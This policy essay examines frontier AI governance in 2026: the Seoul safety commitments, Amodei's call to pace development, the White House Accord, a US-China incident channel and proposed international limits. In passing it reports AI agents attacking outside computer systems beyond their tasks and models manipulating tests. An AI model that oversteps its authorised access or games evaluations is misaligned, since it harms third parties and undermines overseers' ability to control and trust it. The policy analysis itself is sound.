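At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each framework was to explain what level of risk from its models the company would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later. The signatories included Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

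In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta. The other eight, including Mistral, IBM, Samsung and Zhipu, had missed the deadline. xAI had published only a draft, which it promised to finish within three months but took six to complete.

None of these companies faced a penalty for being late. Z.ai later released GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that turned Firefox fixes into working attacks. So a company whose conduct mattered a good deal had missed its deadline, although delivering the document on time might not have changed that release.

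It is harder to judge whether companies kept the more demanding promise, because each company sets its own limits. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking its Seoul promises.

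The commitments did have one lasting result. In September 2025, 16 months after companies made the voluntary commitments in Seoul, California passed its frontier AI law, which requires large developers within the state's reach to publish the kind of safety framework they had promised.

### Calls to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

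His first proposal was that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether it followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. He proposed that companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, followed by an agreement between governments.

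*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three competitors endorsed Anthropic's Dario Amodei within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies already in the lead.

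ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI, by contrast, had promised embedded evaluators too. Days before Amodei's essay, it had also called for mandatory national safety requirements, including common tests, independent assessments and rules for reporting incidents.

Endorsing a slowdown didn't oblige anyone to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition, profit and Trump's opposition as obstacles. Competition law was another, since rivals who agree to limit their output may break it. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need new legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of a company's own precautions, but less clearly true of an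 agreement with competitors on the pace of development.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg got the idea for the pledge from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg sent a draft to the other guests before the lunch and that Huang helped gather support. Five people familiar with the meeting confirmed the account to Politico, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

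The text fills one page, with the signatures on another. Companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" set up four layers of checks, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described them:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and hacking by the model itself.
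2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

Some news reports changed the accord's "should" to "must". The weaker word matters less than it seems, because the signatories added that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", with or without a law (Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The six companies have therefore made a promise, but the accord only recommends the same to other frontier developers.

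The larger weakness is that the auditors would assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company itself decides what it intends. A developer with lax controls could pass if it applied them consistently. The signatories set no minimum standard, although they agreed to meet regularly to develop one.

The auditors' findings would go to the company's directors, and the text does not require the company to publish them or tell the government. A board committee is still useful. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that heard those warnings directly might have acted on them. Such a committee would be a weaker safeguard at Meta, where Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes and can therefore choose the directors.

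The accord has no penalties, and it originally had no deadlines. Dropped duties and missing dates are among the signs of hollowing out described earlier, but detecting a loss of depth also requires a baseline. The offers Anthropic and OpenAI had made in the preceding weeks provide one.

| Subject | Anthropic's proposal | OpenAI's proposal | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Evaluators with lasting, employee-like access | Common tests and independent assessments, plus embedded evaluators | An external auditor, with no stated level of access |
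| Incidents | Evaluators report them | Clear reporting rules | No duty to report |
| Speed of development | Common limits on unchecked progress | Willingness to slow down, with shared ways to decide when | Nothing |
| Law | Governments should make other companies match Anthropic's commitment | Mandatory national requirements | It "may make sense" to legislate later |

OpenAI had gone further in June, proposing a complete federal system in *a blueprint for a federal framework*. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the system would build on existing and pending state laws. OpenAI's president signed the accord, although it included very little of this proposal.

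### Who stayed out, and what followed

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the lunch but didn't sign the accord. Alex Karp of the software company Palantir didn't sign either (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Their reasons are not public. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, so the missing signatures are poor evidence that they oppose safety rules. Their refusal matters mainly because both companies supply computing power and could help detect a breach.

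Meta refused to sign the EU Code, whose safety chapter generally expects independent outside evaluation of the most capable models. A year later, its chief executive drafted a pledge to hire an outside auditor. Meta had voluntarily accepted something close to what it had declined in a form linked to the law. This suggests that Meta objected less to outside scrutiny than to scrutiny a regulator could act on, though its stated objections also covered copyright and legal uncertainty.

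On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group met all six signatories in early December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

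Meanwhile, two of the signatories had done more than the accord required. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, that can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Both companies had promised these steps before the accord existed, so the accord didn't prompt them, but it didn't prevent them either.

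### Whether Zuckerberg's draft emptied the text

On one reading, Zuckerberg, the best-known opponent of a coordinated slowdown, wrote an accord that left the slowdown out. The timing supports this, since four leading developers had endorsed slower development 17 days earlier. But no stronger draft that he might have weakened has become public. By contrast, earlier drafts of the Council of Europe's convention contained a duty that the final text dropped. The accord seems to have been weak from the start, so his influence would have come from choosing what the others discussed.

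A hypothetical example can separate the effect of having a company write the draft from the effect of needing that company's signature. Suppose companies' precautions are rated from 0 to 10, and all six companies are now at level 2. One company wants level 3 and will sign anything up to 4, because 4 is no further from 3 than 2 is. The other five want level 8 and will sign anything above 2.

| Arrangement | Level for the five | Level for the reluctant company | Average |
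|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant company drafts and all six sign | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The five draft and all six sign | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The five sign alone | 8 | 2 | 7 |

Letting the reluctant company write the draft weakens the commitments by one level, while requiring its signature weakens the other five companies' commitments by four. If the White House text resembles this example, the other executives would have gained only a little by drafting it themselves and much more by signing a stricter text without Meta.

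The average of 7 depends on five rivals accepting limits while a sixth goes on as before, and it is doubtful that they would have. Competitive pressure might bring them back down, and that pressure is why Amodei wanted coordination. The reluctant company could also undo much of the others' caution by publishing a dangerous model's weights, so raising it from 2 to 3 could be worth more than it looks.

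Trump was also a reluctant signatory. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that, on the day of the signing, he said he would "never stifle" the technology, and that he had promised not to support calls for guardrails. Zuckerberg's draft is enough to explain the missing limits, but Trump would probably not have signed a text that limited the pace of development, whoever had drafted it.

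On a more hopeful reading, a weak agreement that binds an opponent can be strengthened later. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start", and Amodei used the same words. The best evidence for this view is that the companies, including those that had resisted outside rules, agreed to deadlines in December, within ten weeks of making a pledge that had none. The precedents are the Seoul promise that became Californian law and the Vienna Convention, which led to the Montreal Protocol.

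Responsible Care is the less encouraging precedent. The accord improves on the early version of that programme by requiring outside auditors, but a company that ignores their advice remains a signatory. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the agreed measures or had promised to. The accord therefore requires little new from those companies, and most of its effect would have to come from Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

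A weak text can also take the place of a stronger one. Before the accord, legislators were pressing Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Zuckerberg's idea took shape in conversation with Johnson. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures. Sacks treated the matter as settled, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The tobacco companies' 2001 marketing standards had a similar purpose, but they failed because governments kept negotiating a binding treaty.

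Whether the accord is a first step therefore depends less on its wording than on whether Congress and the states keep working on laws, since that is the companies' main reason to tighten it. The January standards will be an early test. They would correct the accord's worst defect if they defined adequate controls for auditors. If they only repeat the four layers, that would suggest the companies have gone as far as they intend to.

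### What regulators lose by excluding companies

People who want to include companies in governance forums often argue that nobody else knows enough to write the rules, which is partly true of AI. Outsiders can't see how a company trains its models or what went wrong in a private test, and the public learned about many of the hacking incidents from the companies' own disclosures. Mascellino counts four cases at Anthropic in which models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and notes that Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar failures. A regulator without this information might ban the wrong thing.

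But companies don't hold all the relevant knowledge. OpenAI's blueprint says the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in biological, chemical and nuclear defence that no company can match. Governments can also get information from companies without giving them influence over the rules. The EU can demand it by law, and embedded evaluators can collect it first-hand. Even the tobacco guidelines, the strictest of these arrangements, require companies to report.

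| Arrangement | Who wrote the rules | Companies' part | If a company refuses or fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco convention | Governments | Must supply information | National law applies anyway |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts | Commented on drafts | The AI Act applies anyway |
| Seoul commitments | Governments and companies | Agreed the text, then set their own limits | Bad publicity |
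| Responsible Care | The industry | Wrote the codes | No penalty in the early years |
| White House Accord | A company, with help from officials | Drafted, signed and will choose the auditors | Bad publicity |

The EU's arrangement probably lets a convener learn most of what companies know while giving them the least influence. Companies could point out errors and impractical demands, but they couldn't block the text or decide its final wording. They still had some influence, as the softened clause on discrimination shows. Campaign groups complained that the companies had better access to the drafters than they did.

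Companies willing to accept commitments also have a stake in the rules. OpenAI's blueprint was a company's draft of rules for its own industry, and a leading developer might gain from requirements that smaller competitors can't afford. Sacks had an interest in raising this suspicion, since he opposed a slowdown, but it is reasonable. A convener who lets Anthropic or OpenAI draft the rules because it likes their proposals would have no good argument for refusing Meta the same role.

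The case for a company's involvement also depends on the subject. Companies know most about how to test a model, and mistakes in testing hurt everyone, so they can reasonably help to design the tests. Their conflict of interest is strongest over how fast to develop, how large the penalties should be, and who chooses the auditors. On those questions, a forum could take written evidence from companies but exclude them from the decision. It could also publish each draft with the companies' comments, so that outsiders can see which clauses became weaker and at whose request. Outsiders can't see this for the White House text, which circulated privately before the lunch.

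## Choosing members for an AI incident channel and for limits on AI development

Governments and companies are discussing two very different agreements. An incident channel would let governments warn one another when an AI system causes harm across a border or is about to. A limit on development would slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. A government can belong in one from the start and be a difficult member of the other, so a convener has to choose members for each separately.

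### Why an incident channel needs the hostile parties

The United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel in September 2026. It would cover serious incidents involving either country's "superintelligence" models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

Amodei recounts that a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked outside computer systems in 2026. If a similar swarm broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American computers and would have to guess whether an American agency had ordered it. If the company were British, British officials would ask the American government and probably believe the answer. An incident channel is most useful between governments that suspect each other, so excluding hostile governments would leave out the ones that need it most.

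A message can help even if the sender sometimes lies. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 40 percent chance that an attack is deliberate. They expect Washington to send a message saying "this was an accident" after 90 percent of real accidents, and to send it falsely after 30 percent of deliberate attacks. Once the message arrives, their estimate that the attack was deliberate falls to about 18 percent (0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9)). If they expected Washington to send it 90 percent of the time in both cases, they would learn nothing from it.

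If no message comes, the estimated chance of a deliberate attack rises to 82 percent. But Washington might send no message only because the company had not told it about the accident, and the White House Accord doesn't require companies to report incidents. A government that joins the channel therefore needs a law that makes its developers report incidents to it quickly. Otherwise, the channel could make an accident look more like an attack.

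### Why a government might not answer

Reporting an incident reveals which system failed, and perhaps how others could make it fail again. It could also lead to demands for compensation or draw attention to a secret military project. A government with these worries would probably still join the channel, since joining looks responsible and requires little, but then not answer when other members contact it.

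China has cancelled or refused military contacts during disputes with the United States. In August 2022 it cancelled talks on safety at sea because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The terms of entry should therefore be easy to meet and should concern only the channel. Each government would need staff on duty at all hours who can reach its leaders, and the members would need an agreed message format and regular tests. They could also agree that a report is not an admission of legal responsibility. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent kept export controls on chips out of the American proposal when he presented it to Chinese officials (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to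 China*). The United States gave up some bargaining power by doing so, but it also gave neither side an excuse to close the line during a dispute about chips.

The members also have to agree on what to report. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the two governments establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. They could start with a short list of incidents, such as an AI system attacking foreign networks without orders or the theft of a dangerous model's weights. Both governments would have to consent to changes to the list, but either could send a warning without the other's consent, so neither could obstruct the other's use of the channel.

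Other countries also have a claim to warnings. The Soviet government announced the April 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident two days after the explosion, and only after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Within five months governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which is open to every state, and the Soviet Union signed it immediately. Sharing an AI warning widely is riskier, because it may describe a software flaw that criminals could use. The United States and China could keep a direct line for urgent messages and notify other governments when those governments are at risk or once the flaw is fixed.

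### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The Soviet ambassador later recalled giving his telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It carried text rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate a message and think about it. Operators tested the line every hour.

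American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When American aircraft took off to help the *Liberty*, a US Navy ship that Israeli forces had attacked, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why they were flying. But the hotline did not ensure honesty. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops, although those troops had just killed its leader.

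The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with accidents more directly. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required ships to stay clear of each other's formations, banned mock attacks, and made each navy give notice of dangerous exercises. It didn't limit the size of either fleet and had no inspectors or penalties. Officers from the two navies met every year to discuss what had gone wrong, including after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Serious incidents became rarer, though in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

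Both agreements lasted because they required so little. Neither side had to give up a weapon or trust the other's intentions, and a navy that broke the rules could expect the same treatment in return. The naval agreement also supports Kelly and colleagues' case for a habit of talking, since the officers knew each other before an incident happened. For AI, this would mean regular meetings of technical staff, separate from the leaders' summits.

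The comparison is weaker on detection and attribution. A captain knows when his ship has hit another, but a developer may not know that its agents have attacked somebody. Governments can also dispute whose agents were involved more easily than whose destroyer was.

### Abuse of the channel

A member could send a false alarm about a rival's model, hoping the rival would withdraw it. It could also ask questions about a real incident to learn how the rival's systems work, or describe a deliberate attack as an accident.

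Members can agree in advance on rules that limit the damage from misuse of the channel. If a warning never obliges the receiver to act, a false alarm leads only to an investigation. Replies can include only what the other country needs to protect itself. A government that claims an incident was an accident can make the claim more believable by shutting down the AI system and sharing records of what the system did. An attacker could do the same to support a false claim, but it would have to give up the attack.

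A member that lies or fails to answer should stay in the incident channel. Expelling it would end any warnings it might still send, and the other members may need to reach it most urgently when relations are at their worst. They can treat its messages with more suspicion, publish evidence of the lie, or stop exchanging methods for testing models. This is more lenient than the OPCW's treatment of Syria, but membership in the channel gives almost none of the influence over decisions that Syria had through its vote.

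### How much time each member adds to a limit

Members of an incident channel give up very little, but those who agree to limit AI development could fall behind a developer that ignores the limit. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The value of a government's participation in such a limit depends partly on how much time it adds before an outsider catches up.

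The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives rough estimates. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced a pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

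Researchers disagree about how much time they need. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

| Who accepts a pause | Time until an outsider catches up | Enough for a year or two of safety work? | Enough for many years? |
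|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 6 months | No | No |
| United States and China | A couple of years | Yes, barely | No |
| Both, with enforcement everywhere else | As long as enforcement works | Yes | Yes |

The six-month figure dates from 2025 and may be too low. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. But a pause by the United States alone would be short on any of these figures.

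The American and Chinese governments both have reasons to resist limits on AI development. The American government sees its lead as protection. The Chinese government could see a limit as a way to keep it permanently behind, especially if the limit came with inspectors. Each may also expect the other to cheat. The four proposals below differ mainly in how they deal with these concerns.

### The draft treaty, led by the United States and China

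The draft treaty would give the United States and China the first seats on an executive council, which could later admit other states with significant power or influence over AI. Any country could join the agreement, but only a few could change its terms, so that the council could respond quickly as the technology changed. The treaty would ban developers from training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban's threshold is a hundredth of the one in California's law, and it would have blocked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times the limit.

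The members would first offer any holdout both security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If it still refused, they could impose sanctions and visa bans, cut off its supply of chips, and, as a last resort, disrupt its project. To catch cheats, inspectors would have continuing access to the chips, and the United States and China would also gather their own intelligence.

These measures could work against most countries but not against the two leading ones. If either refuses to join, no coalition would be strong enough to enforce the plan. If either cheats after joining, the other's main threat is to start racing again. The American government is the more obvious holdout at present, since Trump has said he would never stifle AI. The drafters accept that the political will doesn't yet exist, and propose building up to the full agreement in stages.

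The drafters also acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that authoritarian governments might gain some new powers, but they think the present course is riskier. Countries outside the council could object that they would face penalties under rules they had little part in writing.

### Amodei's plan, which starts with companies and democracies

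Amodei would start with the actors that are easiest to persuade or compel, first companies and then democracies, and turn to authoritarian governments last, "to the extent this is possible". He adds that these steps need not happen strictly in order. Anthropic gives a reason for putting democracies before authoritarian governments, arguing that the political systems where the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for its use.

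*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws to deal with companies that hold out. The laws would make embedded evaluators compulsory and limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. To deal with companies that cheat, Amodei would also let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports a proposal to keep the export controls on China and have American companies slow down only by as much as they lead. If China broke a promise, they could use what remained of their lead to speed up again.

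*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a model for embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's later proposal for legislation partly answers this objection. The length of the American lead is a bigger problem. If the lead is about six months, American companies can't slow down by the year or two Amodei wants without Chinese cooperation.

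Export controls might lengthen the American lead, but they would also make cooperation harder. Bauschard warns that a very large lead could make Beijing think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which suggested that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the lead became durable.

Lifland proposes the reverse order, in which the United States would first pause AI research as soon as possible to show it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China was determined to race whatever happened, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to. This plan offers China something before asking for anything in return, but the United States would lose part of its short lead before anyone knew whether China would agree to slow down. Amodei, by contrast, thinks pausing AI development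 is neither feasible nor desirable.

### Wagman's pact, which doesn't require trust

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes a much narrower agreement between the United States and China. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that they can reach one without settling their differences over privacy, censorship or military AI, because neither gains from losing control of its own systems. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does without help, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests. When these signs showed that dangerous abilities were arriving faster than safeguards, each side would slow or pause particular kinds of development.

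The narrow subject gives China and the United States less to obstruct. Wagman thinks restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained. By her reasoning, if China stayed out, the United States would have little reason to slow down, so China could not benefit from American restraint while racing ahead. She does not expect perfect verification, but she would make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

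The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering, offers a possible model for such costs. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then examine transactions with those countries more closely. Cloud providers and chip suppliers could similarly scrutinize buyers from countries with weak AI controls. This would put less pressure on a great power than on other countries. For example, the FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it.

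The pact's weakness is that each side would have to slow down just as its developers neared a major advance, when cheating would be most valuable. Suppose inspectors would catch half of all breaches. If a breach is worth 10 units in an ordinary year, a penalty just above 20 would deter it. If it is worth 50 units near a breakthrough, the penalty has to exceed 100. The companies would also supply many of the measurements. If the pact limited AI to 50 percent of a company's research, a company already at 45 percent would have good reason to redefine "research" so that its reported share stayed under the limit.

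### A universal agreement through the UN

A UN agreement would be open to all 193 members from the start. Everyone bears the risk of an AI disaster, so everyone has a claim to take part. Broad membership would also leave fewer places for developers to move to avoid the limits. If a few states blocked the text, the others could take it to the General Assembly, as supporters of the nuclear test ban did.

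A holdout would face little beyond diplomatic pressure unless members added trade measures of their own. Members could have an international agency look for cheating, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, and let it refer serious cases to the Security Council. But the United States and China each have a veto there, so a universal agreement could punish many countries that have no frontier developers but not the two with the most powerful ones. It might also take too long, since the test ban had still not taken effect thirty years after its adoption.

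The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a possible model for combining a small core with universal membership. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts at disarmament talks in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons then obtained changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, and the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968. France and China did not join until 1992. An AI treaty could also start with a draft from a few leading countries, which others would negotiate changes to and then join, but 24 years would be far too long to leave out a country whose AI was only months behind theirs.

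### Members for each agreement

None of these proposals can produce a lasting limit without both the United States and China. Amodei's domestic measures could begin first, because they don't need China's consent, while the two governments negotiated a pact like Wagman's. The draft treaty's stricter limits would have to wait until both governments accepted inspections, and the UN could open the resulting agreement to everyone else. The two agreements would have different members and treat the same actors differently.

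| Actor | Incident channel | Limit on development | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Members from the start, however bad their relations | Both must join, with inspections, before any long pause | If only one could build frontier models, that country could start alone |
| Countries that make or trade chips | Members only if an incident could affect them | Early members, because they can help enforce the limit | If developers stopped needing large numbers of special chips |
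| Other governments | Receive warnings that concern them | Join later, without a veto | If one of them gained a leading developer, it would have to join sooner |
| Frontier developers | Report to their own governments | Obey national law and give evidence, without a vote | If governments could detect incidents themselves, they would rely less on company reports |
| A member that cheats | Keeps its place on the line | Loses benefits but still has to accept inspections | If inspectors could detect breaches within days, admitting an unreliable state would be safer |

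The entry for the United States and China is the most disputed. *America First* argues that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore slow AI progress without a global agreement. The small gap between the best Chinese and American models on Epoch AI's tests seems to contradict the paper's claim, but Chinese companies may be keeping up partly by learning from American ones. In that case, the gap would stay about the same if American companies slowed down.

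A short slowdown could test this. In his November essay, Amodei proposed waiting periods of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which is too little to solve the safety problem. But if Chinese progress also slowed, the United States would have less need for an early agreement with China. If Chinese companies closed the gap instead, the United States would know it couldn't slow down much further alone.

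A limit on AI development could include a likely cheat more safely if other members could verify its compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, on pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities. Because the dialogue and the incident channel grew out of the same talks, Chinese officials might come to see the channel as a first step towards inspections of their laboratories and stop answering it. Using separate teams and meetings for the channel and the talks on limits would let the warnings continue if those talks failed.
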